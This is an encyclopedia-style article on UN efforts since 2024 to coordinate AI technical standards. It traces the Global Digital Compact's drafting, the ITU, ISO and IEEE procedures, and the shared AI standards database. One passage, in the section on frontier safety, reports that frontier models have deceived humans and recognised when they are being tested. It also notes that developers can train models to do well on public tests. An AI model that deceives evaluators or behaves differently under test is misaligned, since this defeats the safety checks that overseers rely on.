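# UN coordination of international AI standards since the 2024 advisory body report

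## International standards, the UN and frontier AI: the background

Since 2024 the United Nations has tried to coordinate the technical standards that various organisations write for artificial intelligence (AI), and to link that work to political talks open to every government. The effort began with a proposal for an "AI standards exchange" in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Three days after the report came out, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. A shared database of standards, a series of standards summits, a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed.

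None of these bodies builds or inspects AI models. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable ones. The UN's work can make those models safer only if someone writes a standard that addresses the right dangers, the companies follow it, and someone outside the companies checks that they do. How much the UN can do at each step depends on who writes standards and what a UN resolution can require.

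### What a standard is

A standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets requirements, definitions or test methods. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under the formal definition, reproduced by Croatia's national standards body (HZN), the document must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body".

Home broadband over a telephone line, for example, relies on a technical standard. The modem in the house and the equipment at the other end of the line often come from different manufacturers, but they work together because both manufacturers followed the same published description of how to send data over copper wire. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes that description. It has more than 6,000 such standards in force, called Recommendations, which are optional until a country writes them into law.

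One example of an AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation that develops or uses AI should adopt a policy for managing it, name the people responsible, assess the risks, audit the results and correct what went wrong. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things.

Standards are likely to have less force in AI safety than the broadband case suggests. ITU says its Recommendations are generally followed partly because they let networks connect. A manufacturer that ignores the broadband standard ends up with an unusable modem. Ignoring ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't make a developer's model work any worse, so pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator or a large customer.

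The type of standard a company has followed also matters. Some standards only define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) does for AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that standards bodies had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency", so such standards are needed. Test-method standards describe how to measure something so that two laboratories get comparable results. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) does this for machine-learning systems that sort items into classes. Management-system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, apply to the organisation. ISO/IEC (2021) define a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, plus the processes for achieving them.

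Suppose a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. A definitions standard could define how much help counts as dangerous. A test-method standard could specify which tasks to give the model, how hard testers should try to get dangerous answers, and how to score the results. A management-system standard would cover whether the developer has a process for running such tests and acting on the results. The developer sets much of that process, including how much risk it will accept, so it could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that outsiders consider dangerous.

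### Who writes AI standards

ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and IETF supplied the entries in the shared database when it opened in 2025, according to ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had counted 3 AI standards from the first four organisations in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. Of the 117, 79 came from ITU, 29 from ISO and IEC together, and 9 from IEEE. The count is a poor guide to influence over general-purpose models, since many of ITU's AI standards concern the use of machine learning in telecoms networks.

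ITU is a UN agency whose members are states, though companies can join its standards arm as "Sector Members". UKTIN's *ITU International Telecommunication Union*, a British guide to the organisation, traces ITU's working principle, "contribution-led, consensus-based", back to 1865. Roughly every four years an assembly sets questions, and study groups answer them with draft Recommendations. Under the "alternative approval process" (AAP), once a study group agrees that a draft is mature, states and Sector Members normally get four weeks to comment, according to ITU's *About AAP*. ITU puts the average time to approval, not counting drafting, at two months, compared with about four years for approval and publication until the mid-1990s. Companies have the same opportunities as states on this fast route, but drafts with regulatory implications go through a slower procedure in which member states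 have the final say. A safety standard for powerful AI models would probably have to go through the slower procedure if governments meant to regulate with it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are outside the UN. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are private, like the American National Standards Institute, and some are arms of government, like the Standardization Administration of China. These bodies take part through technical committees (ISO/IEC, 2019). The two organisations share a subcommittee on AI called SC 42.

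An ISO standard goes through a series of ballots, which ISO sets out on its page on voting:

- A proposal goes to the countries that participate in the relevant committee for three months. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five countries must nominate experts.
- The experts write a working draft. They act as individuals at this stage and do not represent their countries.
- The committee comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus.
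- All ISO members then have three months to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
- A final yes-or-no ballot lasts two months and uses the same thresholds.

These ballots alone take eight months, not counting drafting, which is slow for a field in which developers release new models several times a year. Under the consensus procedures of ISO and IEC, committees must resolve substantial objections, but the voting rules allow a standard to pass even if a minority remains opposed. So neither the United States nor China can veto a standard alone, although either can delay one by raising objections that the committee has to work through.

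The other two organisations are communities of practitioners. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose working groups draft standards. A wider group of volunteers then votes on each draft. At least 75% of that group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the yes-or-no votes must be in favour. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules of the internet, has no formal membership, and anyone can join the discussion on its mailing lists. The chair of each group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus" rather than counting votes. A few people may still object, as long as the group has dealt with their objections on the merits.

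### What the UN can require

ITU is the only one of these five organisations that belongs to the UN system, and it answers to its own member states. The Secretary-General cannot order it to write a standard, and has even less power over ISO or the IETF.

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and adopted the Compact. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, it "may make recommendations" to members, but these do not bind them. The same is true of the Compact, which is an annex to a resolution, the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Euronews (2024) noted at the time that the Pact and the Compact were non-binding, which left it unclear whether governments would carry them out. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, as it does most of its resolutions, usually after informal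 negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. The absence of a vote is therefore weak evidence that governments intend to act.

The General Assembly has firmer control over the UN's own bodies than over states or companies, as the wording of its 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, shows. The resolution "establishes" the Panel and the Dialogue and "requires" candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but it only "encourages" states and the private sector to support the work financially. It places no duty on AI developers and confines both bodies to the non-military domain.

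The Security Council is the only UN organ that can impose obligations on all member states in matters of peace and security. The United States and China each hold a veto there. Even a binding decision would bind only governments, which would have to enforce it on companies through national law. The UN itself cannot license an AI company, enter its premises or fine it.

A resolution can still have effects when someone other than the UN wants the result. A government that wants to regulate may find it easier to copy wording that other governments have already accepted, and engineers choose to follow thousands of ITU Recommendations that no treaty imposes on them.

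### Frontier models and frontier safety

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model drops out of the category as better ones appear. Frontier safety is the work of finding and limiting severe harm from these models, whether through misuse or loss of human control. It calls for several measures from developers that ordinary product safety does not, or not in the same form.

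Before a frontier model is released, evaluators test it for dangerous capabilities by trying to get it to do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the model doesn't do it, the result is harder to interpret than if it does, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have behaved differently under test. Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a UN News report on the first Global Dialogue, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, as saying that frontier models have proved capable of deceiving humans and of understanding when they are being tested. These tests are also hard to write into a standard, because standards are public and change slowly, developers can train a model to do well on a public test, and some test material is too dangerous to publish. A standard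 could probably cover how to run and report the tests more easily than it could cover their contents.

Testing achieves little unless developers act on the results, so thresholds specify when they must. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might commit to withholding a model that gives real help with biological weapons until it has shown that its filters block such requests. Thresholds are hard to set because the level must be fixed before anyone knows which model will reach it, and because the company that sets it has a commercial interest in setting it high.

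Frontier safety also involves securing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model with enough computing power and can train away its refusals. The safeguards that the developer built around its own service do not apply to the stolen copy.

Incident reporting means telling regulators or other developers when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for this in November 2026. He argued that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

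His request came at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he also called for talks on a common framework for AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own account, lists the framework's proposed elements, including common approaches to testing, "clear safeguards and standards" and independent evaluation of advanced models. The list has no separate item for capability thresholds or the security of weights. Those two requests also reach furthest into a company's own decisions, since they concern when it holds back a product and how it guards its most valuable file.

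### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

- 27 October 2023: The advisory body starts work with an online meeting, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's own chronology.
- December 2023: The advisory body publishes its interim report.
- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity.
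- 19 September 2024: The advisory body publishes its final report, with the proposal for a standards exchange.
- 22 September 2024: Member states adopt the Compact.
- July 2025: ITU, ISO, IEC and partners launch the standards database in Geneva.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly establishes the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- 25 September 2025: A high-level meeting in New York launches the Global Dialogue.
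- 2–3 December 2025: ITU, ISO and IEC hold the International AI Standards Summit in South Korea.
- February 2026: Guterres announces the appointment of the Panel's 40 members, as United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit* records.
- June 2026: The Panel warns that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", in words that Johnson quotes.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva; GDN Online reports that its purpose is discussion and not a treaty.
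- September 2026: US President Donald Trump and AI executives conclude an agreement built mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: In Bridgetown, Guterres urges member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year.
- 24 November 2026: Guterres asks the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems", in the summary of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

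## The standards exchange proposed in 2024 and the text governments adopted

The advisory body published its plan for a standards exchange on 19 September 2024, and governments adopted the Compact three days later. The plan devotes thirteen paragraphs to the exchange, covering the case for it and its members, tasks and yearly summit. The Compact's only sentence on AI standards does not create a forum. That sentence predates the plan, though it reads like a shortened version of it.

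### Many standards, few agreed terms

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI began its argument with a count of AI standards, which rose from 16 in 2020 to 58 in 2022 and 117 by June 2024. If the figures in its chart follow the order of the legend, ITU accounts for about two-thirds of the 117, including 32 of the 43 added in 2023.

The numbers came from the organisations themselves and from World Standards Cooperation, a partnership of IEC, ISO and ITU that had mapped AI standards in June 2023. The count excludes IETF standards and all national standards, so the real total was higher.

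The advisory body's first complaint was that these standards mostly addressed specific questions and shared no common vocabulary. Without agreed definitions, there was no agreed way to measure a quality such as transparency. Under one standard, for example, a system might count as transparent if its developer lists the sources of the training data, while another might require that a customer can find out why the system refused a loan. A company could meet only one of these standards, and a buyer who saw only the word "transparent" would not know which.

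The advisory body's second complaint was that technical and ethical standards had diverged. Some standards served a narrow technical purpose or helped an organisation check its own product. Others tried to express ethical principles, which computer scientists and social scientists often interpreted differently. The advisory body favoured "socio-technical" standards, which would cover how people use a system and how it affects them, as well as how engineers should build it. It admitted that this approach "remains aspirational". It also found that there were few agreed standards on AI's energy consumption and that standards bodies paid little attention to human rights in how they work.

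Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the advisory body that inconsistent standards raised their costs, but the body did not estimate the cost or name any two standards that conflict. A growing number of standards is not a problem in itself, since medical scanners and telephone networks need different ones. The missing definitions are a stronger argument for an exchange. If two laboratories both report that a model passed a safety test, nobody can tell whether their results agree without knowing what each one measured.

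### How the exchange would have worked

Under recommendation 3, the exchange would have kept a register of definitions and of standards "for measuring and evaluating AI systems", rather than of all AI standards. A reader could have looked up "safety" and seen each organisation's definition alongside the tests that used it.

The exchange would also have debated and evaluated standards and the processes that produced them. This was the most intrusive part of the plan, because it would have let outsiders judge how ISO or ITU does its work. The advisory body did not say what criteria these outsiders should use or what would happen after a poor review. The exchange's last task was to identify where new standards were needed, though no organisation would have had to develop them.

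The exchange's members would have represented national and international standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and the proposed scientific panel. The advisory body did not settle who would choose them, how many seats each group would have or whether they would vote. The exchange would have consulted the panel on technical questions and a proposed policy dialogue between governments on ethical, legal and political ones.

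If the panel had reported that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, its representatives could have brought that finding to the exchange. Staff there would have searched the register for a standard on how testers should check for this and, if they found none, could have listed a gap. A committee at ISO and IEC, or a working group at IEEE, could then have proposed a standard, which would have gone through the usual ballots and taken the usual time. The exchange could have helped identify the gap sooner, but it would have had no control over the proposal or the ballots.

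The exchange's staff were to come from a new AI office in the UN Secretariat. In its first year the office would have helped ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE set up the exchange. These organisations would therefore have built the exchange that was meant to evaluate their own standards and methods. This would probably have made them more willing to take part, and might also have made the evaluations less strict.

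If they agreed, the same organisations could jointly lead a first AI standards summit and hold another every year to keep up momentum. To bring in economic, ethical and human rights concerns, the advisory body wanted to involve the OECD, the World Trade Organization, the UN human rights office, UNESCO, and the UN agencies for labour and for intellectual property. It also wanted the exchange to work with existing projects such as Britain's AI Standards Hub, and to share tools organisations could use to check their own compliance.

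The advisory body did not want the UN to add its own AI standards to those that already existed. For the time being, it wanted the UN to do no more than provide a forum "for discussing and agreeing on standards". It added that an international agency might one day verify compliance with formal safety standards.

The advisory body wanted an early discussion of risk thresholds and safety frameworks across countries, but it assigned this to the policy dialogue rather than the standards exchange. That division is reasonable, since how much risk to accept is a political choice. Even a fully working exchange would therefore have dealt mainly with how to measure a danger. Governments and companies would have decided elsewhere when a model is too dangerous to release, which is one of the most important questions for frontier models.

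### How the Compact's wording changed

Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the negotiations on the Compact. They circulated the first full text, the zero draft, on 1 April 2024, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024).

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024) was the most ambitious version on standards. In it, governments would have called on international and national standard-setting organisations to promote "the harmonization of AI standards", which means making their requirements match so that a product that meets one standard also meets the others. The UN's planned scientific panel would have supported "common assessment methodologies, AI definitions and taxonomies". Its planned yearly dialogue would have promoted standards on non-military AI safety that came out of the AI safety summits, which began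 in Britain in 2023.

The United Nations' *GDC rev.1* (2024), which followed on 15 May, changed the call for harmonised standards to a call for the "development and application" of AI standards, "building on work by ITU". It kept the panel's role in definitions, replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts, and dropped the passage on promoting safety standards.

Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 26 June. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) describes it as lighter in some places and stronger in others, and the wording on standards changed in both ways. The co-facilitators now called on standards bodies to collaborate through World Standards Cooperation, among other routes. They also asked for "interoperable" standards, which can differ as long as products or test results that follow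 one remain usable under another. But they removed definitions and assessment methods from the panel's mandate, and gender equality from the aims of AI standards.

The sentence reached nearly its final form in revision 3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July. It no longer mentioned World Standards Cooperation, and "adoption" had replaced "application". In a separate paragraph, a promise to share best practices and promote common understanding had replaced a promise to support interoperable "safety standards". The adopted sentence differs from the revision 3 version only in a comma, a spelled-out abbreviation and an added reference to the UN's development goal on health.

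None of these texts explains the changes. The removal of ITU and then of World Standards Cooperation may reflect rivalry between the organisations or between their supporters. Naming ITU would have put a UN agency ahead of ISO and IEC, while naming World Standards Cooperation would have favoured all three over IEEE and the IETF. The final wording avoids favouring any of them because it names no organisation.

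The co-facilitators put revision 3 of the Global Digital Compact under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. Objections reopen only the passages they concern, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). Global Radar's blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) lists the European Union, the G77 group of developing countries, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those that objected. The objections affected 35 paragraphs (International IDEA, 2024).

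Alexander (2024) sent revision 4 of the Compact to a mailing list of internet-governance specialists on 28 August, noting that it still included the AI panel and the dialogue. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that revision 4 differed only slightly from revision 3 and that states again objected under the silence procedure before the 29 August deadline. Another version followed on 6 September, and governments adopted the Compact on 22 September.

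Anyone other than member states had little chance to influence the final wording on standards. DNSRF recounts that after a consultation in May, the next open session was on 22 August, and that only member states took part in the talks from July. Revision 2, which removed definitions from the panel's work, and Revision 3, which removed World Standards Cooperation, were both made between the May consultation and the August session.

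### Whether any draft contained an exchange

The standards organisations later mistakenly traced the exchange to the Compact. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* states that "Articles 58, 59 and 60" of the Compact proposed an AI standards exchange, and it presents the shared standards database as a response. Paragraph 58 calls on standards bodies to collaborate, paragraph 59 concerns linguistic and cultural diversity, and paragraph 60 concerns training and access to computing power. The exchange and its name come from the advisory body's recommendation 3.

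The AI chapters of the zero draft, revisions 1, 2 and 3, and the adopted text do not mention an AI standards exchange. The closest phrase is "Data exchanges and standards", a heading in the chapter on data, where governments wanted to make data sets easier to share. The sentence on AI standards is the same in the July and September texts, so an exchange could have appeared in a draft of the Compact only if negotiators added it in the last few weeks and then removed it. DENIC's account of revision 4 makes that unlikely.

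The error matters because it suggests that governments mandated the database, which they did not. Member states asked standards bodies to cooperate, and the call for an exchange came from a group of experts who served in a personal capacity and reported what they called a "majority consensus".

The sentence on standards took its final form on 11 July, more than two months before the advisory body published its final report. The report includes results from a survey of experts that ran from 9 to 21 August, so governments could not have read the final version and weakened its proposal when they settled the sentence.

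Influence in other directions is possible. The advisory body's December 2023 interim report came early enough to affect the zero draft, and both that draft and the final report include a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The advisory body could also have read the first three drafts, which were public. The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology surveyed experts for the advisory body and ran the 22 August consultation on the Compact. Ideas could easily have travelled through its staff, though the dates alone cannot prove that they did.

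The only clear trace of the advisory body in the adopted text is in paragraph 63, on money for AI training and computing in poorer countries, which refers to the body's recommendation for a global fund. Negotiators had been arguing over this paragraph since April. The matching paragraph of revision 3 has no such reference, so they added it between July and September. By then they evidently knew about at least one of the recommendations, but they did not change the sentence on standards.

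### What governments adopted

In ITU's numbered copy of the Compact, the main AI commitments start at paragraph 55. In that paragraph, governments promise to assess where AI is heading, make their approaches to governing it compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. In paragraph 56, they commit to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

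In paragraph 57, governments asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators during the session that ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The co-facilitators would work out terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue for the Assembly to adopt. The talks opened on 17 January 2025 and produced a first draft on 19 March, according to the schedule in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The Assembly established both bodies in August 2025.

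In paragraph 58 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments call on standards bodies to collaborate on "interoperable artificial intelligence standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". They did not include the proposed standards exchange, set a deadline, appoint anyone to follow up or define "safety". Apart from ITU, the standards bodies are outside the UN and did not negotiate the text, so an ISO committee, for example, could ignore the call without breaking any commitment of its own.

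Governments weakened paragraph 63 before adopting it. The zero draft provided for a global AI fund with a target of US$100 million at its launch in 2025. Revision 2 kept the fund but removed the figure. Under the adopted text, the Secretary-General is to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options" for the Assembly to consider. The paragraph earmarks no money for standards work, although lack of money is one reason experts from poorer countries may find it hard to attend committee meetings.

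Paragraph 74 commits governments to review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 82nd session, which starts in September 2027. The zero draft had called for such a meeting every two years, starting two years earlier, in the 80th session. The review will draw on a progress report by the Secretary-General and is the first opportunity the Compact itself provides for governments to revisit the sentence on standards. Some negotiators hoped to give the review a larger role, and a July 2025 draft of the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue assigned the review's co-facilitators to lead negotiations on AI, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

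The table sets the advisory body's plan beside the adopted text.

| Element | Advisory body's proposal | The Compact as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | An AI standards exchange | None; a call on standards bodies to collaborate (paragraph 58) |
| Definitions | A shared register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems | No provision; the Panel's role in definitions disappeared in revision 2 |
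| Evaluation | Debate on the quality of standards and on how organisations write them | No provision |
| Gaps | A duty to identify where new standards are needed | A general call for the "development" of standards |
| Participants | Standards bodies, companies, civil society and the scientific panel | Standards bodies |
| Scientific advice | Representatives of the panel take part in the exchange | A Panel with no stated role in standards (paragraph 56) |
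| Political advice | Close ties between the exchange and the policy dialogue | A Dialogue with no stated role in standards (paragraph 56) |
| Staff | An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on a wider digital office (paragraph 72) |
| Summit | Yearly, with ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE in the lead, if they agree | No provision |
| Aims of standards | Common language, global interoperability, attention to human rights and social effects | Interoperability, safety, reliability, sustainability, human rights |
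| Power to require a standard | None | None |
| Follow-up | Quarterly progress reports by the AI office to member states | One high-level review, from September 2027 at the earliest (paragraph 74) |

The proposal and the adopted text are most alike in their aims. Governments agreed with the advisory body that AI standards should work together across borders and respect human rights, but they created no mechanism to achieve this.

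### What became of the AI office

The advisory body proposed a small AI office, partly because member states had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". The office would have reported to the Secretary-General, advised him on AI and served the panel, the dialogue and the exchange. Some of its staff would have come on loan from other UN agencies.

Governments were already negotiating over a different office. Under the zero draft of April 2024, they would have recommended a dedicated office for digital and emerging technology, with a presence in Geneva. Under revision 2, they would have committed themselves to a "lean office". In the adopted paragraph 72, they were more cautious and asked the Secretary-General to consult member states and then submit a proposal to the General Assembly covering the office's functions, structure, location, staff and budget. The new office was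 to absorb the office of the Envoy on Technology and coordinate digital work across the UN.

The result was the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which succeeded the envoy's office at the start of 2025. ODET covers the whole digital field, not only AI, so it is at best a partial substitute for the AI office. It came from a plan that was in the Compact months before the advisory body published its own. Paragraph 72 gives ODET no task in AI standards. The adopted text left out the exchange, which also lost its intended staff.

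### Whether a stronger text was possible

A defender of paragraph 58 can argue that any agreement was hard to reach. States broke the silence procedure twice in six weeks, and those that objected to revision 3 included rich and poor countries that usually want different things from the UN. Unanimity also has value. Amandeep Singh Gill, then the Secretary-General's technology envoy, called the Compact the first "truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI, though his own office had supported the process (Gill (2024), *Global Digital Compact*). A text that set up a UN forum to evaluate the work of ISO or IEEE might have lost some of the governments that prefer to leave standards to industry. The defender can add that, since the UN cannot give those organisations orders, a request was the most that governments could usefully adopt.

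No known draft contained a standards exchange, so no state had occasion to reject one, which weakens the argument that the need for consensus kept it out. Public accounts of the 35 disputed paragraphs do not show whether they included the sentence on standards. The same governments also agreed to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, both more visible than a standards forum, so consensus did not rule out new institutions in general. Timing better explains the exchange's absence, because adding it after 19 September would have meant reopening, within three days, a text that had already failed twice.

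Critics take the opposite view, that negotiation removed what was useful. The exchange was never in the drafts, so its absence is not evidence for this. Better evidence is that in June the co-facilitators removed the panel's work on definitions and assessment methods, which matched part of the exchange's first task. The dialogue's role in promoting safety standards had gone by May. Only a request to collaborate remained, and ISO, IEC and ITU were already collaborating. They had mapped AI standards together a year before the Compact. The critics are largely right that paragraph 58 asked for little that was new.

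The size of the loss to frontier safety is less certain. Shared definitions would have helped evaluators in different countries compare their results, and that work could have started in 2025 without any company's consent. But neither the panel nor the exchange could have made developers use the definitions. The exchange's search for gaps might have been more useful, because standards bodies tend to write what their members propose, and a company has little reason to propose a strict test for its own models. The Compact did not assign that search to anyone. Standards bodies can fulfil paragraph 58 by cooperating on telecoms networks or machine learning vocabulary, without ever discussing how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

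The organisations acted quickly on the part that suited them. In October 2024, within a month of the Compact, World Standards Cooperation proposed a shared database of AI standards, according to ITU. A database can serve much of the purpose of the register in recommendation 3, but evaluating the standards in it and identifying missing ones requires people with the time and authority to do so.

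## The shared standards database and the standards summits

ITU, ISO and IEC launched the AI Standards Exchange Database in Geneva on 11 July 2025, during ITU's yearly AI for Good summit. Their partners were IEEE, the IETF and the AI Standards Hub, a joint British project of the Alan Turing Institute, the national standards body and the National Physical Laboratory. The work took about nine months. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standards bureau, called it a "fast-track operation" at the launch, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

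### What the database lists

Each contributing organisation appoints a contact person, who describes its AI publications after consulting the technical groups that wrote them. Price (2025) reports in *Research Tools*, citing the database's FAQ, that ITU lets these contacts add and change entries themselves. The database therefore reflects how each organisation describes its own work.

An entry gives a publication's title, abstract, date and status, and names the organisation and committee behind it. It also lists the industry where the AI is used, the human activity it automates, the application area and any known use cases. For instance, an ITU standard on the quality of machine-learning software used as a medical device would be listed under healthcare, and the human activity might be diagnosis. At the launch, Jamoussi searched for AI in health, narrowed the results to IEEE and found three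 standards.

The database accepts international and national standards, technical specifications, technical reports and papers, guides and "other publications". Its status field separates standards in force from drafts under development.

The database had over 700 entries at its launch and over 800 by 30 March 2026, according to ITU's *REPORT ON PP RESOLUTION 214 (BUCHAREST, 2022)* (2026), which went to the organisation's governing Council. By June 2026, the front page of ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* gave the total as more than 870.

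The database includes drafts, reports and guides, so these totals can't be compared with the 117 AI standards that the advisory body counted in June 2024. The rise of about 170 in a year doesn't mean 170 new standards either, and some of it may come from new contributors. Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standards bureau, names two that were not there at the launch, ETSI (a European telecoms standards body) and TTA (a South Korean one), in *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026).

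ITU has probably supplied more than half of the entries. In March 2026 it counted over 470 of its own AI publications, finished or in progress, while IEEE (2025) reported contributing over 100 entries at the launch. As in the advisory body's count, much of ITU's share covers topics that have little to do with general-purpose models, such as predicting phone call quality, balancing the load on mobile networks and compressing images.

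### What a user gets

The database describes standards but does not contain the standards themselves. According to ITU, entries link to pages where users can download or buy the text. ITU publishes almost all of its Recommendations for free, and the IETF also publishes its documents for free. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, partly because sales help fund the system that produces them, and IEEE sells many of its own.

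The database is most limited where the advisory body hoped a register would help. Someone who wants to know how ten standards define "transparency" can find the titles in a few minutes, but must then open all ten documents and pay for several of them. A large company can absorb that cost, but it is more of an obstacle for a small firm or a regulator in a poor country.

ITU and ISO generally circulate working drafts only among their members, so an outsider may be able to see only a draft's database entry. The entry is still useful, because a government laboratory that finds a draft on a subject it knows well can ask its national standards body for a place on the committee before the text is final.

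ITU planned a coordination committee of the contributing organisations to decide on the data fields, oversee updates and ensure that contributions continued. Its March 2026 report to the Council mentions the database but not the committee. The catalogue was also to offer training courses on standards from 2026, and by June its front page listed three components: the catalogue itself, training and a news service.

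### A search for tests of general-purpose models

Suppose a government evaluator wants an agreed method for testing a new general-purpose model before its release. Standards bodies usually call such a system a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The titles in this example come from lists that ITU and the AI Standards Hub publish, not from a live search of the database. They cover only ITU's work, so they may omit relevant projects at ISO, IEC or IEEE.

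| ITU standard | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models – Benchmark* | Adopted March 2025 | Tests of understanding, generation and reasoning |
| F.748.77, *General framework of foundation models assessment* | Approved 14 December 2025, published 11 March 2026 | The steps of an assessment and the general criteria |
| F.748.74, *Framework for the evaluation of multimodal foundation models* | Listed under a final number | Models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images |
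| F.748.46, *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents based on large scale pre-trained models* | Dated March 2025 | Agents built on large models |
| F.748.52, *Requirements and evaluation methods for retrieval augmented generation of large scale pre-trained models* | Dated March 2025 | Models that look up documents before they answer |
| F.PEM-LLM, *Performance evaluation methods for large language model inference service* | Listed under a working name, usually the sign of a draft | Speed of a language model service |

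The dates and titles of the March 2025 standards come from two AI Standards Hub catalogue pages, *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* and *ITU-T X.1752 (01/2022)*. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) gives the dates for F.748.77.

The evaluator would find a good deal of help measuring how well the model performs. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes a benchmark with multiple-choice and open questions at several levels of difficulty. The general framework adds a workflow and six criteria: functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability. The metrics for models that handle speech and images as well as text include word error rate and BLEU. Word error rate is the share of words a system gets wrong in a transcript. BLEU scores a translation by how many runs of words it shares with a human translation. Both metrics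 need a correct answer to compare with.

In its descriptions, ITU does not mention any test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. "Security" might include some of this, but ITU does not say so in the description. The benchmark's results could also mislead someone who took them for a safety rating, because a high reasoning score counts in a model's favour even though the same skill could make the model more useful to an attacker.

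The database's categories would not help the evaluator much either, because they cover a standard's industry and application, and biological misuse is neither. A keyword search would find a relevant standard only if its title or abstract used the same words as the search, and standards bodies have not agreed on common terms.

### Register, debate and gaps

The speakers at the launch presented the database mainly as a way to find standards. Sung Hwan Cho, the president of ISO, said that regulators, companies and developers would benefit from a single point of access. Onoe thought that a full picture would help standards bodies coordinate their work. Only Paul Gaskell, a British official, offered evidence from experience, saying that users of a similar catalogue at the AI Standards Hub had reported that it improved their awareness and understanding of standards. That catalogue is smaller than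 the database but draws on more organisations, with nearly 300 standards from 15 organisations, according to the Hub. Gaskell gave no figures, and greater awareness of standards does not necessarily mean that companies follow them.

Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, was more cautious, calling the database a "very valuable step" but no more than that, and saying that success would be measured by the real effects of standards. (The transcript mistakenly attributes these words to Gaskell.) Kathleen Kramer, the president of IEEE, compared agreement on the database's potential to agreement on world peace, which everyone favours without knowing how to achieve it. *UN adds to global AI governance push with centralized standards database* (Hersey, 2025) also reported that contributors saw the database as only part of a solution.

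The advisory body wanted an exchange to keep a register, debate the quality of standards and identify gaps. As a register, the database is broader than the advisory body asked for, since it covers AI standards of every kind, but it has no shared list of definitions.

The database has no mechanism for debate, but at the launch Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said he wanted standards bodies to meet regularly to discuss how their standards worked in practice and to act on the feedback. He said governments and industries were often confused by the number of standards, some of which might overlap or be unfit for purpose. He also said the usual cycle for developing standards was "not fit for purpose" for AI. But he opposed centralising the work, because nobody yet knew all the directions AI would take.

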